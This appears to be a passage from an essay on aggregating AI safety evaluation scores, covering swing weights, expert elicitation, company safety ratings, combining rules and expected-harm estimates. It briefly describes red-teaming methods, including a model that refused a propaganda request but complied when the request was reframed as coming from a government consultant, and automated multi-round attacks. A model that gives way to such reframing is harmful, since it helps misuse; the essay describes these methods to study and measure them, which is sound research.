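|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology questions answered correctly | 20% | 40% | 60 | 0.30 |
| Jailbreak attempts that succeed | 5% | 45% | 100 | 0.50 |
| Harmful agent tasks completed | 10% | 30% | 40 | 0.20 |

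The expert imagines a release that scores at the most dangerous level on all three tests and decides which score she would move to its safest level first. She picks jailbreaks, so that change, called a swing, gets 100 points. She judges that the virology swing would reduce the risk 60% as much and the agent swing 40% as much, so they get 60 and 40 points. Dividing each number by the total of 200 gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

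To use them, we rescale each score so that the safest level is 0 and the most dangerous is 1. Release A scores 35% on virology, 15% on jailbreaks and 20% on agent tasks, which become 0.75, 0.25 and 0.50. Its composite is

$$0.3 \times 0.75 + 0.5 \times 0.25 + 0.2 \times 0.50 = 0.45.$$

Release B scores 25%, 33% and 15%. By the same steps its composite is 0.475, so B looks slightly more dangerous.

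Now suppose that 85% of jailbreak attempts succeed against another model, and the developer extends the range of that test to 85% but keeps the weights. This halves the rescaled jailbreak scores of A and B. A's composite is now 0.39 and B's is 0.30, so A looks clearly more dangerous, although neither release has changed. The developer should have changed the weights too. The jailbreak swing is now twice as large, so it should have 200 points instead of 100 if each percentage point matters as much as before. With the corrected weights of 0.20, 0.67 and 0.13, B again ranks as more dangerous than A.

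A statement such as "jailbreaks count for half" therefore can't be interpreted without the range of the jailbreak score. In the original table, virology has a smaller weight than jailbreaks, but each percentage point on the virology test counts for more (3 points, versus 2.5 for jailbreaks). For standardised scores, the relevant range is one standard deviation. If the standard deviations are 5, 15 and 5 percentage points, the same judgements give weights of 24%, 60% and 16%.

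The expert can usefully repeat the exercise in the opposite direction, starting with a release that has the safest score on every test and making one score worse at a time. If she says that virology knowledge hardly matters when jailbreaks almost never work, then the importance of one score depends on another, and no fixed weights will represent her view.

In pairwise comparison, the expert judges each pair of swings separately, saying how many times as much one matters as the other. Suppose she says that A matters twice as much as B, B three times as much as C, and A four times as much as C. The first two answers imply that A matters six times as much as C, which contradicts the third. A common solution is to take the geometric mean of each swing's ratios to all three swings, including its ratio of 1 to itself, and rescale the results to add up to 1. Here that gives weights of 56% for A,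 32% for B and 12% for C. The method exposes inconsistent answers, but the number of comparisons grows quickly, from ten for five tests to 2,080 for 65.

Experts who disagree can reconsider their answers in a Delphi study, where they answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and answer again. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) suggests a version for grading companies' safety policies, with a workshop between the two rounds. Discussion can reveal that somebody misread a question or knew something the others didn't. People may also agree for social reasons, so I would keep the first-round answers and check whether the more extreme ones would change the decision. The paper doesn't weight the rubric's seven criteria, though it acknowledges that they are unlikely to be equally important.

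### Cooke's method

A panel's average depends on how much weight each expert gets. The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a method, often called the Classical Model, that weights experts by how well they answer questions with known answers. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) describes how it works.

The organisers ask about the quantities they want to know and about calibration quantities from the same field. The experts don't know the calibration values, but the organisers do, or will find out later. For each quantity, an expert typically gives a median and a range that should have a 90% chance of containing the true value. The organisers then calculate two scores from the answers to the calibration questions.

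The first score, statistical accuracy, is a p-value from a test of how well an expert's probabilities fit the true answers, and a poor fit gives a low score. If an expert's 90% ranges are sound, about nine out of ten true values should fall inside them. With sound ranges, seven or more out of ten would fall outside by chance only about once in 110,000 times, so an expert with that record almost certainly gives ranges that are too narrow. The second score, informativeness, is higher for narrower ranges. Without it, an expert could do well by giving ranges too wide to be useful.

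Multiplying the two scores gives the expert's weight. Experts whose statistical accuracy is below a cut-off get no weight, and the cut-off is whichever value gives the combined forecast the best score. The combined forecast is a weighted average of the experts' probability distributions. Averaging the ends of their ranges is easier but can make the forecast badly overconfident. If one expert's range is 1–3% and another's is 7–9%, averaging the ends gives 4–6%, which both experts consider unlikely.

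Experts vary widely in statistical accuracy. According to Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, fewer than a third of the experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate. In the typical study, the most accurate expert's p-value was about 890,000 times that of the least accurate.

### Comparisons with equal weighting of experts

Colson and Cooke's 2017 paper compares performance weights with equal weights in those 33 studies, which date from 2006 to March 2015. The panels had 4 to 21 experts and answered 7 to 17 calibration questions. When the researchers scored the forecasts on the same questions they used to set the weights, performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies. The combined score was on average 3.4 times as high.

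That comparison favours performance weights because it tests them on the same questions used to set them. Colson and Cooke therefore also set the weights with 80% of the calibration questions and tested them on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times if the methods were equally good. Their average advantage fell from a factor of 3.4 to 1.4. In a study labelled San Diego, performance weights had a higher combined score than equal weights on the original questions but less than half the score of equal weights on new ones.

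The combined score also hides a trade-off. On new questions, the performance-weighted forecasts were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones but had only about 75% of their statistical accuracy. Multiplying 2 by 0.75 gives 1.5, close to the overall advantage. The performance-weighted forecasts therefore scored higher overall by giving narrower but somewhat less reliable ranges. A developer worried about a rare catastrophe might reasonably prefer the wider ranges, because false confidence could do far more harm than vagueness.

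Clemen had reviewed economic forecasts and found the simple average hard to beat. He was the first to test the method on questions that had not been used to set the weights. He removed one calibration question at a time, recalculated the weights and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights beat the simple average in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng extended the analysis to 28 studies and found a significant advantage for performance weights, but found none when they later extended it to 40.

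Cooke argues that removing one question at a time is biased against his method. In his example, one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads and the other gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both have the same weight, and the combined forecast is 50%. If we remove one tail, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the forecast for tails drops to 32%. We then test that forecast on the tail we removed. Removing a head has the opposite effect, so the forecast always favors the wrong outcome.

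The objection is sound, but it explains only part of the loss. On new tosses of a fair coin, the same lopsided forecast would give the actual result a probability of 68% half the time and 32% the other half, for a geometric mean of 47%. That is better than 32% but worse than the 50% from equal weights. Weights calculated from a few questions are unstable, and that should count against them in any fair test.

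In a larger analysis by Eggstaff and colleagues, which used every possible division of the questions, performance weights did better in 45 of 62 studies. After removing overlapping and subdivided studies, Colson and Cooke count 54 successes in 73 studies across the two analyses. Cooke has a stake in the result, though the older data are public and other researchers have used them. Bolger and Rowe (2014) criticised the weighting of experts in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, and a 2015 reply with the same title objects that their evaluation didn't use the public data on experts' performance.

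Performance weights probably help, but mostly when the panel includes an expert with good statistical accuracy. Their average advantage on new questions was a factor of 1.54 when the best expert's statistical accuracy was above 0.05, and 1.14 otherwise. The method also takes a lot of work, and Hanea and Nane call it "fairly demanding" in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*.

Good calibration questions about AI would ask experts to predict results that will soon be measured, such as how many fabricated facts per 100,000 responses OpenAI's grader will find in the next release of ChatGPT. The answers would show whether experts can forecast misbehaviour, but they wouldn't directly test the experts' swing weights, because there is no known correct weight for a virology test to check against. A developer could still give more influence over the weights to experts who answer these questions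 well, but the 33 studies tested estimates of quantities, so they provide little evidence that this would improve a composite.

### Setting a rule or judging each case

Experts can decide in advance how much weight each score will get, or they can review all the evidence on one release and reach an overall verdict. Psychologists call the first approach mechanical prediction, regardless of who chose the rule, and the second clinical or holistic judgement.

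Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) reviewed about 20 studies that compared human judges with statistical formulas on questions such as whether a prisoner would reoffend. The formula did at least as well as the judges in all but one. In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) combined 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate than human judgement on average. Depending on the analysis, mechanical prediction was substantially better in 33–47% of the studies, human judgement was substantially better in 6–16%, and the two did about equally well in the rest. Mechanical prediction was still more accurate when the judges were experienced, and its advantage was larger when they had information from interviews.

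Formulas can predict better than expert judges partly because they are consistent, whereas a tired or distracted judge may give different verdicts on the same evidence. Dawes removed this inconsistency by using regression to find the weights that best reproduced a judge's own predictions, and then using those weights in place of the judge. In all five comparisons from his 1979 paper, the model predicted the outcome better than the judge did. For the Illinois judges who predicted students' grades, the correlation between predicted and actual grades rose from 0.33 to 0.50.

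However, the judges' particular weights contributed little to the models' performance. Random weights with the correct signs did at least as well as the models of the judges in three of the five comparisons. Judges seem to be good at telling whether each measure should raise or lower the overall score, but they seem to combine the measures poorly.

A developer could model its own safety committee in the same way. The committee would rate, say, 100 invented sets of test results, and regression would find the weights that best reproduce its ratings. The small number of released models would not limit this method, because the developer can invent as many cases as the committee is willing to rate. The weights would represent the committee's opinion, including its mistakes, but the developer would apply them consistently.

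Grove and colleagues' result may not carry over to decisions about releasing AI models. Most of the formulas in such studies came from records of earlier cases with known outcomes, and no such records exist for severe harms from AI. The tests also change with every generation of models, whereas a formula for predicting grades can use the same measures for years. Formulas should still have the advantage of consistency, though, since that doesn't depend on knowing the outcomes of earlier cases.

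### Facts that the formula omits

A common objection to relying on a formula is that a person may know a rare but decisive fact. Meehl's example was a formula that predicts whether a professor will go to the cinema on a given evening. If we learn that he has just broken his leg, we should ignore the formula. Similarly, before an AI release, an engineer might discover that a bug disabled the model's tools during the cyber tests, or that the company plans to give the model internet access the day after release.

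Nobody should release a model because of a score known to be wrong. It is harder to decide when to allow exceptions, because reviewers who often override the formula end up judging whole cases again. Suppose a formula gives the right yes-or-no verdict in 80 of 100 cases, and a reviewer overrides it in ten. The reviewer improves on the formula only if more than five of those ten are among its 20 errors. Ten cases picked at random would include two of the errors on average.

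This calculation treats releasing a dangerous model and delaying a safe one as equally bad. If the first error is nine times as bad as the second, it makes sense to delay a release whenever the chance that the model is dangerous is above 10%. A reviewer would then have to be more than 90% sure that a model was safe to release it against the formula's result. A sensible rule would let reviewers stop a release fairly easily but require strong, specific evidence to overrule a warning.

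A written record of overrides also helps. If reviewers keep citing the same factor, such as signs that the model recognised the tests, the developer should measure it for every model and add it to the formula.

### Two ratings of AI companies

Public ratings of AI companies already use weights set by experts. These ratings assess companies' practices and policies, not the deployment risk of a particular model. That risk also depends on how much harm the model is capable of doing, so a careful company can still build a dangerous model.

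The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute collected the evidence and gave it to seven independent experts, who each graded the areas in their own field. They graded each area holistically, deciding for themselves how much each indicator mattered. The institute then averaged the experts' grades within each area and gave the six areas equal weight in the overall grade. Some indicators use models' results on safety benchmarks, but the grades apply to companies rather than individual models.

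The Future of Life Institute has published a table of risk-identification indicators with fixed percentage weights alongside its index. The weights are nested, so a criterion's overall weight is the product of the percentages along its branch. Classifying known risks gets 40% of the score, and half of that goes to covering the risks in the research literature, so this criterion has a weight of 20%. Whether outside testers have the right expertise to find unknown risks gets 33% of 30% of 20%, or about 2%. Giving all 12 of the lowest-level criteria the same weight changes the companies' scores but not their order, which from first to last is Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI.

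*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) used a similar structure to assess the published safety frameworks of 12 companies. The researchers, from the AI risk management nonprofit SaferAI, scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria and weighted the criteria by their own judgement of importance. The four main areas (risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance) count equally. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

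The published figures allow us to recalculate the scores for risk identification with equal weights for its nine lowest-level criteria.

| Company | Published score | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 32% | 22% |
| Anthropic | 26% | 22% |
| Meta | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 14% |
| xAI | 22% | 18% |
| G42 | 17% | 14% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 14% |
| Magic | 12% | 7% |
| Amazon | 11% | 12% |
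| Microsoft | 7% | 9% |
| Naver | 7% | 4% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% |

The two sets of scores correlate at 0.88, and only four of the 66 pairs of companies clearly change order. Anthropic moves just ahead of OpenAI (22.2% against 21.7%), because OpenAI did best on the two criteria for known risks, whose combined weight falls from 40% to 22%. Magic falls behind Amazon, Microsoft and Cohere. Cohere's rise comes almost entirely from its 75% score for prioritizing severe and probable risks, a criterion with a published weight of only 2.4%.

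A criterion's influence on the ranking also depends on how widely its scores vary. Internal processes for finding unknown risks have a weight of 14%, but every company scored either 0% or 10% on them, so they can separate two companies by at most 1.4 points. Coverage of known risks has a weight of 20%, and its scores ranged from 10% to 75%, so it can separate two companies by up to 13 points, about nine times as much.

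The order of the top two companies is just as sensitive to the weights. Anthropic leads OpenAI by one percentage point because it scored much higher on governance. OpenAI would come first if governance's weight fell from 25% to below about 19%, with the rest split equally among the other three areas. Stelling and colleagues give slightly different area scores in two of their tables, but both sets give about the same threshold.

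The scores also measure what companies have written down, which may differ from what they do. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third overall.

A rating's scope can matter more than its weights. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, partly because Meta's framework contains more explicit commitments on modelling risks and on monitoring models after release. On AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also uses evidence from outside the frameworks, Google DeepMind scored 20% and Meta 5%.

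## Averages, products, worst cases and cut-offs

Equal, fitted and expert weights are all used in a weighted sum. A developer can also multiply the scores, take the worst one, or set a separate cut-off for each test. Choosing a different rule can change the result in ways that adjusting the weights cannot.

Suppose we score three models from 0 to 1 on dangerous capability and on safeguard failure, where higher means more dangerous.

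| Model | Dangerous capability | Safeguard failure | Average | Product | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

By the average, the three models are equally dangerous. B is the most dangerous by the product and the least dangerous by the maximum. A weighted sum can't reproduce either ranking, because B's scores lie exactly halfway between those of A and C, so its weighted sum does too. If capability has a weight of 0.7, for example, the composites for A, B and C are 0.66, 0.50 and 0.34.

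### What each rule assumes about harm

Adding makes sense when harms have separate causes. If we expect a release to cause three serious incidents through misuse and two through accidents, we expect five in total. Adding probabilities is only approximate, and it works only when they are small. Two independent causes, each with a 1% chance of producing an incident, give a 1.99% chance of at least one, but two with a 50% chance each give 75%, not 100%.

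Multiplying makes sense when harm requires several things at once, as in the earlier example of dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. If a model has a 50% chance of being able to help an attacker and its safeguards have a 50% chance of failing, the chance of both is 25%, provided the two are independent. If the safeguards instead fail on 80% of the requests the model can help with, the chance is 40%. Attackers look for requests where both happen, so multiplying two overall averages may understate the risk.

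Most releases involve both patterns, so one could multiply the scores for the things each threat requires, then add the results across threats.

With the maximum, one bad score is enough to make the composite bad. This is reasonable when each score covers a different harm that would be unacceptable by itself, such as a biological attack or a cyberattack. It suits the three models above less well if harm requires both capability and safeguard failure. Model C, for example, would get a bad composite because its safeguards nearly always fail, even though it can do little that is dangerous.

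A product also needs a meaningful zero, which standardised scores don't have. Two very safe z-scores of −2 multiply to 4, and so do two very dangerous ones of +2. Raw scores can also lack a meaningful zero. On a test with four answers to each question, a model that answers at random scores about 0.25. If its safeguards fail 90% of the time, the product of its score and failure rate is 0.225. A second model that scores 0.5 and has a failure rate of 40% gets 0.20, so it looks safer than the first. Rescaling the test so that random guessing scores zero changes the products to 0 for the first model and 0.13 for the second.

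### Compensation

A combining rule allows compensation if a good score on one test can make up for a bad one on another. Suppose model B's capability rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The table shows how far safeguard failure would have to fall under each rule to keep B's result the same.

| Rule | Safeguard failure that offsets the rise |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (the ordinary average) | 0.10 |
| Geometric mean (here, the square root of the product) | 0.28 |
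| Maximum | None |
| Separate cut-offs of 0.6 on each score | None |

The geometric mean ranks models in the same order as the product but keeps the original scale. When a model's two danger scores differ, the geometric mean gives a lower risk than the average, because the lower score has more effect on it. If safeguards never fail, the result is zero however capable the model is.

The geometric mean does the opposite when higher scores mean more safety. Subtracting each score in the first table from 1 turns A into (0.1, 0.9), leaves B at (0.5, 0.5), and turns C into (0.9, 0.1). The geometric means are still 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3, but now the highest number means the safest model. So B is the most dangerous of the three if we multiply danger scores and the safest if we multiply safety scores. An ordinary average gives the same safety ranking with either kind of score.

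If the scores are independent probabilities, multiplying danger scores gives the probability that both problems occur, which is the right calculation when harm requires both. Multiplying safety scores gives the probability that neither occurs, which is the right calculation when either problem is enough to cause harm. Evaluators who use a geometric mean therefore have to decide whether high scores should mean danger or safety, and a safety dashboard discussed below shows how much this choice can matter.

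A single formula connects the average, the geometric mean and the maximum. For two scores, it is

$$M_p = \left(\frac{x_1^p+x_2^p}{2}\right)^{1/p}.$$

Setting $p = 1$ in a power mean gives the average. As $p$ approaches zero the result approaches the geometric mean, and as $p$ grows it approaches the maximum. With danger scores and $p = 2$, models A and C score 0.64 and B still scores 0.5. A very bad result counts for more than it would in an average, but it doesn't determine the score alone. Choosing $p$ is a judgement, like choosing weights, but it is harder to explain to a board.

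Separate cut-offs can represent either picture of harm. A rule that blocks a release if any score is above 0.8 blocks A and C, whereas a rule that blocks it only if both scores are above 0.4 blocks B. But cut-offs ignore how far a score is from the limit. With a limit of 0.6 on each score, a model at (0.59, 0.59) passes and one at (0.61, 0) fails, even though the product of its scores is zero.

Rules without compensation are also sensitive to noise. If ten tests each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly flagging a safe model, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. Noise inflates the maximum too. If a model's true score is the same on five tests and each result has a random error with a standard deviation of three points, the highest result will be about 3.5 points too high on average. Adding tests makes this worse, so a model can look more dangerous just because the developer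 tested it more thoroughly.

### A precedent from the Human Development Index

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) faced the same choice with its Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income. Until 2010 the index was the arithmetic mean of three scores between 0 and 1, and since then it has been the geometric mean. For Benin, UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) give scores of 0.628 for health, 0.396 for education and 0.550 for income. Their geometric mean is 0.515, slightly below the arithmetic mean of 0.525, because the scores are uneven.

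Rodríguez, the head of research at UNDP's report office, defended the change in *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*. He argues that a country which has just suffered an HIV epidemic should put more emphasis on health than before. Under the old formula, the value of a gain in health didn't depend on how bad health already was.

But the geometric mean still lets a high score on one measure make up for a low score on another, sometimes at strange rates. Ravallion (2011) calculated in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* that an extra $0.52 of income per person would outweigh the loss of a year of life expectancy in Zimbabwe, while a year was worth about $9,000 in the richest countries. Because the geometric mean responds to proportional changes, doubling an income score from 0.01 to 0.02 makes up for halving a health score from 0.6 to 0.3. Rodríguez replies that the index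 measures people's capabilities, not the value of their lives, and that income adds much more to those capabilities in poor countries. In NYU DRI's *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), a critic agrees that the old formula was dubious but objects that its replacement created new problems.

UNDP still uses an arithmetic mean within education to combine the schooling adults have had with the schooling children can expect. It considers full compensation reasonable there because many poor countries have adults with little schooling but are trying to get every child into school. An AI developer could similarly average the scores from several jailbreak tests, which measure much the same thing, and then use a stricter rule to combine that average with a virology score.

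### The Systemic Risk Index

EuroSafeAI has built a public dashboard that lets users switch between rules for combining scores. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) describes the index behind it, which covers 18 models and uses 1,188 test items from 19 public benchmarks. The items fall into four categories from the EU's Code of Practice: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

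The researchers first gave each model the original items but left these results out of the index, because a model may have seen public benchmarks in training. They then altered each item in four ways: rewording it, making it more or less formal, changing how it was framed, or asking the model to reconsider its answer. Finally, they put the request into a simulated deployment with instructions, documents, a conversation history and some pressure to complete the task. In one example, Llama 4 Maverick refused a plain request to create AI that spreads propaganda against feminist movements, but began to design the system when the same request came from a supposed government consultant with meeting notes attached.

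Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher means safer. Where a benchmark had no reference answer or fixed scoring rule, two language models graded the responses. The models agreed with human graders about as well as the humans agreed with each other.

The average score weights the altered requests and the simulated deployments equally. The worst-case score takes a model's lowest result on each item, across all the altered and simulated versions, and averages these results. The table shows eight of the 18 models.

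| Model | Altered requests | Simulated deployments | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.7 | 93.2 | 89.9 | 73.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.3 | 88.1 | 83.7 | 65.4 |
| Grok 4.5 | 79.8 | 75.0 | 77.4 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.6 | 72.3 | 72.4 | 35.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 78.5 | 66.2 | 72.4 | 50.3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 80.3 | 64.3 | 72.3 | 49.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 69.0 | 51.5 | 60.3 | 30.8 |
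| Mistral Small 4 | 51.1 | 38.5 | 44.8 | 16.2 |

Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.7 Flash have almost the same average, but Llama's worst-case score is about 14 points lower than the others', so its bad responses must be spread over more items. A user who rephrases a request after getting a safe answer is therefore more likely to get an unsafe answer from Llama than from the other two. The worst case is a better guide to what a persistent attacker could achieve, while the average is closer to what happens when people ask once.

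### What changes when the rule changes

Worst-case scores were 15 to 37 points lower than the averages, but both ranked the 18 models in nearly the same order. Only five of the 153 pairs of models changed order, and two of those involved Llama 3.1 8B. Models that respond safely to one version of a request tend to respond safely to the others, so the two rules produce similar rankings. In the example of models A, B and C, by contrast, one score rises exactly as the other falls.

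A cut-off makes the difference much larger. With a cut-off of 60 points, 16 of the 18 models would pass on their averages but only seven on their worst cases. Lowering the cut-off to 30 for the worst-case scores would let the same 16 through. A developer that switches from one rule to the other therefore has to reset its cut-offs, even if the ranking barely changes.

Worst-case scores also depend on how many versions of each request the evaluators try. If a model had an independent 90% chance of handling each version safely, it would handle every version safely for 59% of requests with five versions each, and for 35% with ten.

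Mistakes in the rewriting also affect the worst case more. In a check of 96 rewritten items, covering three of the five versions, a human judged that 83% still tested the same harm as the original, but only 67% did for manipulation. If each of the three versions has a 17% chance of testing something else, and the errors are independent, 42% of items have at least one faulty version. A faulty version might get a better or a worse response, but the worst-case rule keeps only the worse ones. Some of the gap between the two scores may therefore come from these mistakes rather than the models.

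The worst-case setting applies only to different versions of the same item, so good categories can still offset a bad one. Each company's published worst-case score is a plain average of its four category scores. xAI scores 59.6 and Z.ai 59.3, so they look equally safe. But in harmful manipulation, the weakest category for both, xAI scores 41.4 and Z.ai 48.1. Z.ai would clearly rank ahead if the lowest category score decided the result.

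As in SafeRBench, weighting the groups equally gives individual tests unequal weights. The loss-of-control group contains a single benchmark, a set of multiple-choice questions on topics such as whether the model would seek power. This benchmark counts for 25% of the total, while each of the 11 tests of harmful manipulation counts for about 2%.

### Capability in the index

The safety scores describe how models respond to harmful requests. To take account of what the models can do, Emmerson and colleagues let users combine the safety score $s$ with a capability score $c$, using the formula

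$$\text{score}(w) = s^{1-w} \times (100-c)^w.$$

The capability score comes from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general measure of model capability. A slider sets the weight $w$. At $w = 0$ capability has no effect, and at $w = 1$ the least capable model gets the best score, no matter how it behaves.

With $w = 0.5$, the formula is the geometric mean of safety and lack of capability. Take a capable and fairly safe model with $s = 84$ and $c = 58$. Its score is

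$$\sqrt{84 \times 42} = 59.4.$$

A weak and much less safe model with $s = 45$ and $c = 15$ gets

$$\sqrt{45 \times 85} = 61.8,$$

so it comes out slightly ahead.

For deliberate misuse, this order is defensible. If $s$ is the percentage of harmful requests that a model handles safely, the capable model responds unsafely to 16% of them. An attacker who made ten independent attempts would have an 83% chance of getting at least one unsafe response from it. The weak model would comply sooner, but it is much less capable and its answer might be useless. Multiplying capability by the unsafe share, in line with the joint-requirement picture, also gives the capable model a slightly higher risk score (0.093 against 0.083).

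The order is wrong for harms that require little capability, such as encouraging a vulnerable user's delusions or pushing the developer's products. These harms depend mainly on how often the model misbehaves, and the weak model misbehaves more than three times as often.

A more general problem is that the formula multiplies safety scores and so treats capability as a separate source of harm. A model with a perfect safety score of 100 and a capability of 58 would get 64.8, while a model that is safe only half the time and has a capability of 15 would get 65.2. If harm requires both capability and unsafe behaviour, the perfectly safe model should have no risk. There is good reason to give capability some weight of its own, since a perfect test result doesn't prove perfect safety, and someone might steal the model or find a new jailbreak. But that hardly justifies ranking the perfectly safe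 model below one that fails half the time.

The order of the capable and the weak model also depends on details unrelated to their risk. The two tie when $w$ is about 0.47, so a small movement of the slider reverses their order. A harder version of the capability index could also reverse it. If it lowered their capability scores from 58 and 15 to 48 and 10, their combined scores would be 66.1 and 63.6, although neither model had changed.

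General capability is an indirect measure of dangerous capability. The dashboard includes WMDP, a test of knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction, but only as a diagnostic that doesn't count towards the grade. WMDP is also close to saturated, since every company's models score below 10 out of 100 for safety on it. CySecBench, one of the safety tests, already depends partly on capability because a complete answer with working code gets the worst mark, so applying $c$ as well counts that ability twice.

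### What users understood

Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 volunteers to explore the dashboard without guidance and then rate 13 statements about it. Twenty said they understood what the score represented, and 20 said they knew whether a higher score was better. Seventeen said they could tell whether they were looking at an average or a worst case, and 14 said they understood how the choice between the two could affect a company's ranking. Sixteen said they understood how the capability weight could affect the ranking.

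Participants found the limits of the scores harder to grasp. Ten agreed that they understood what the score doesn't represent, and 12 agreed that the dashboard makes clear that one aggregate score can't show that an organisation is safe. The study used a small convenience sample and asked people how well they understood the dashboard, without testing whether they could, for instance, predict what moving the slider would do. Still, the answers suggest that people can learn to read a composite more easily than they learn what it leaves out.

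### Profiles instead of a single number

Another response is not to combine the scores. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 commercial models on chemical and biological risks and reported a profile for each that follows the steps of misuse. It measured knowledge with 3,773 multiple-choice questions, and defence with 298 scenarios in which an automated attacker pressured the model over five rounds. It also asked 200 open-ended technical questions and recorded how often the model gave no answer and how severe its answers were when it complied.

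| Model | Knowledge | Defence | Refused or empty | Severity when it complies | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −3.07 | 65.3 | 0% | 69.6 | 69.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.63 | 73.3 | 10.5% | 77.1 | 69.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.33 | 99.6 | 23.0% | 75.7 | 58.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.40 | 96.3 | 12.0% | 72.8 | 64.1 |

The knowledge score is the average of the biology and chemistry scores, on a scale where the mean of the 12 models is zero. Jin and colleagues argue that adding it to a rubric score and a percentage would be meaningless because the units differ. Standardising or swing weighting would deal with the units, so this objection alone isn't decisive. Multiplying the scores for each step would reflect an attacker's need to complete them all, but the knowledge scale includes negative numbers and has no point that means "no knowledge". The refusal rate and the defence score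 also overlap heavily (rank correlation 0.87), so multiplying all the entries would count refusals twice.

Their stronger argument is that a single number doesn't show how a model reached it. The last column of the table is expected harm, which Jin and colleagues report alongside the profile and calculate by multiplying the share of questions answered by the severity of the answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo and DeepSeek V4 Pro have almost the same expected harm. GPT-3.5 answers every question, but its answers are less severe, while DeepSeek refuses one question in ten and gives more dangerous information in the rest. If only answers with a severity above 75 enabled an attack, and each model's answers were all as severe as its average, only DeepSeek would be dangerous. DeepSeek's refusals would also give little protection against someone who asked twice, if the second attempt had an independent chance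 of success.

Profiles also depend on measurement choices. Most of Claude Opus 4.5's missing answers were empty responses, probably because a filter outside the model blocked them. If these count as safe, the model has the lowest expected harm of the 12. If only explicit refusals count, and each empty response is assumed to be as severe as the model's usual answer, its expected harm rises to 73.0, and GPT-5.5 has the lowest value at 66.3. The automated judge also gave higher marks than three human experts, by 24 points for defence and 18 for severity. Jin and colleagues therefore use the scores to compare models and not as absolute measures of risk, so the scores are also unsuitable for fixed cut-offs.

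Anyone deciding whether to release a model still has to combine the parts. The profile alone shows which of two models is safer only if one is at least as safe on every entry. If we count less knowledge as safer, this holds for only eight of the 66 pairs among the 12 models. For the other 58, someone has to judge whether, for example, better defence makes up for more severe answers. Publishing the profile alongside a composite score and its formula would let others check that judgement, and would show a developer whether to work on refusals or on what the model says when it complies.

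## From a composite score to an estimate of harm

A composite score depends on how hard the questions were, which tests the evaluators chose and how they rescaled the results. A score of 70 out of 100, where higher means more dangerous, therefore doesn't mean that a release has a 70% chance of causing harm. Harder capability questions could lower the score to 60 even though the release would be just as dangerous.

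To estimate harm, evaluators also need to know how often the relevant situation arises, how often the model fails in it, how often the safeguards miss the failure, and how much harm follows. The expected harm in a year is the product

$$H = N \times a \times f \times m \times h.$$

Here $N$ is the number of requests and $a$ is the share of them in which the situation arises. The model fails in a share $f$ of those cases, the safeguards miss a share $m$ of the failures, and each missed failure causes harm $h$ on average. Safety evaluations mostly measure $f$ and $m$. Capability evaluations have some bearing on $h$, because a more capable model's harmful answers can do more damage. Neither kind of evaluation measures $N$ or $a$, which depend on who uses the released model and for what.

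Each factor has to apply to the cases that remain after the previous step, so $m$ is the share of the model's actual failures that the safeguards miss, not the share of all harmful requests that they miss.

### A worked example

Suppose a company expects its new assistant to receive a billion requests a year. Some users will ask whether they can take two medicines together, and the company worries about dangerously wrong answers. It tests the model on 500 such questions and gets ten dangerous answers, a failure rate of 2%. The company has only rougher estimates of the other factors that determine harm.

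| Factor | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that ask about combining medicines | 0.005% | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| Of those, dangerous answers | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| Of those, answers that the safeguards miss | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Chance that a missed answer puts someone in hospital | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

The middle values give 100,000 questions, 2,000 dangerous answers, 400 missed answers and four hospital admissions a year. Multiplying the low values gives 0.05 admissions and multiplying the high values gives 320, but the four estimates are unlikely to all be that far off in the same direction.

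A more realistic range treats the errors as independent and each row as a 95% interval on a logarithmic scale. The first three factors could each be off by a factor of 2, which is 0.30 in base-10 logarithms, and the last by a factor of 10, which is 1. Their combined uncertainty is

$$\sqrt{3 \times 0.30^2 + 1^2} = 1.13,$$

or a factor of about 13. The range is therefore roughly 0.3 to 54 admissions.

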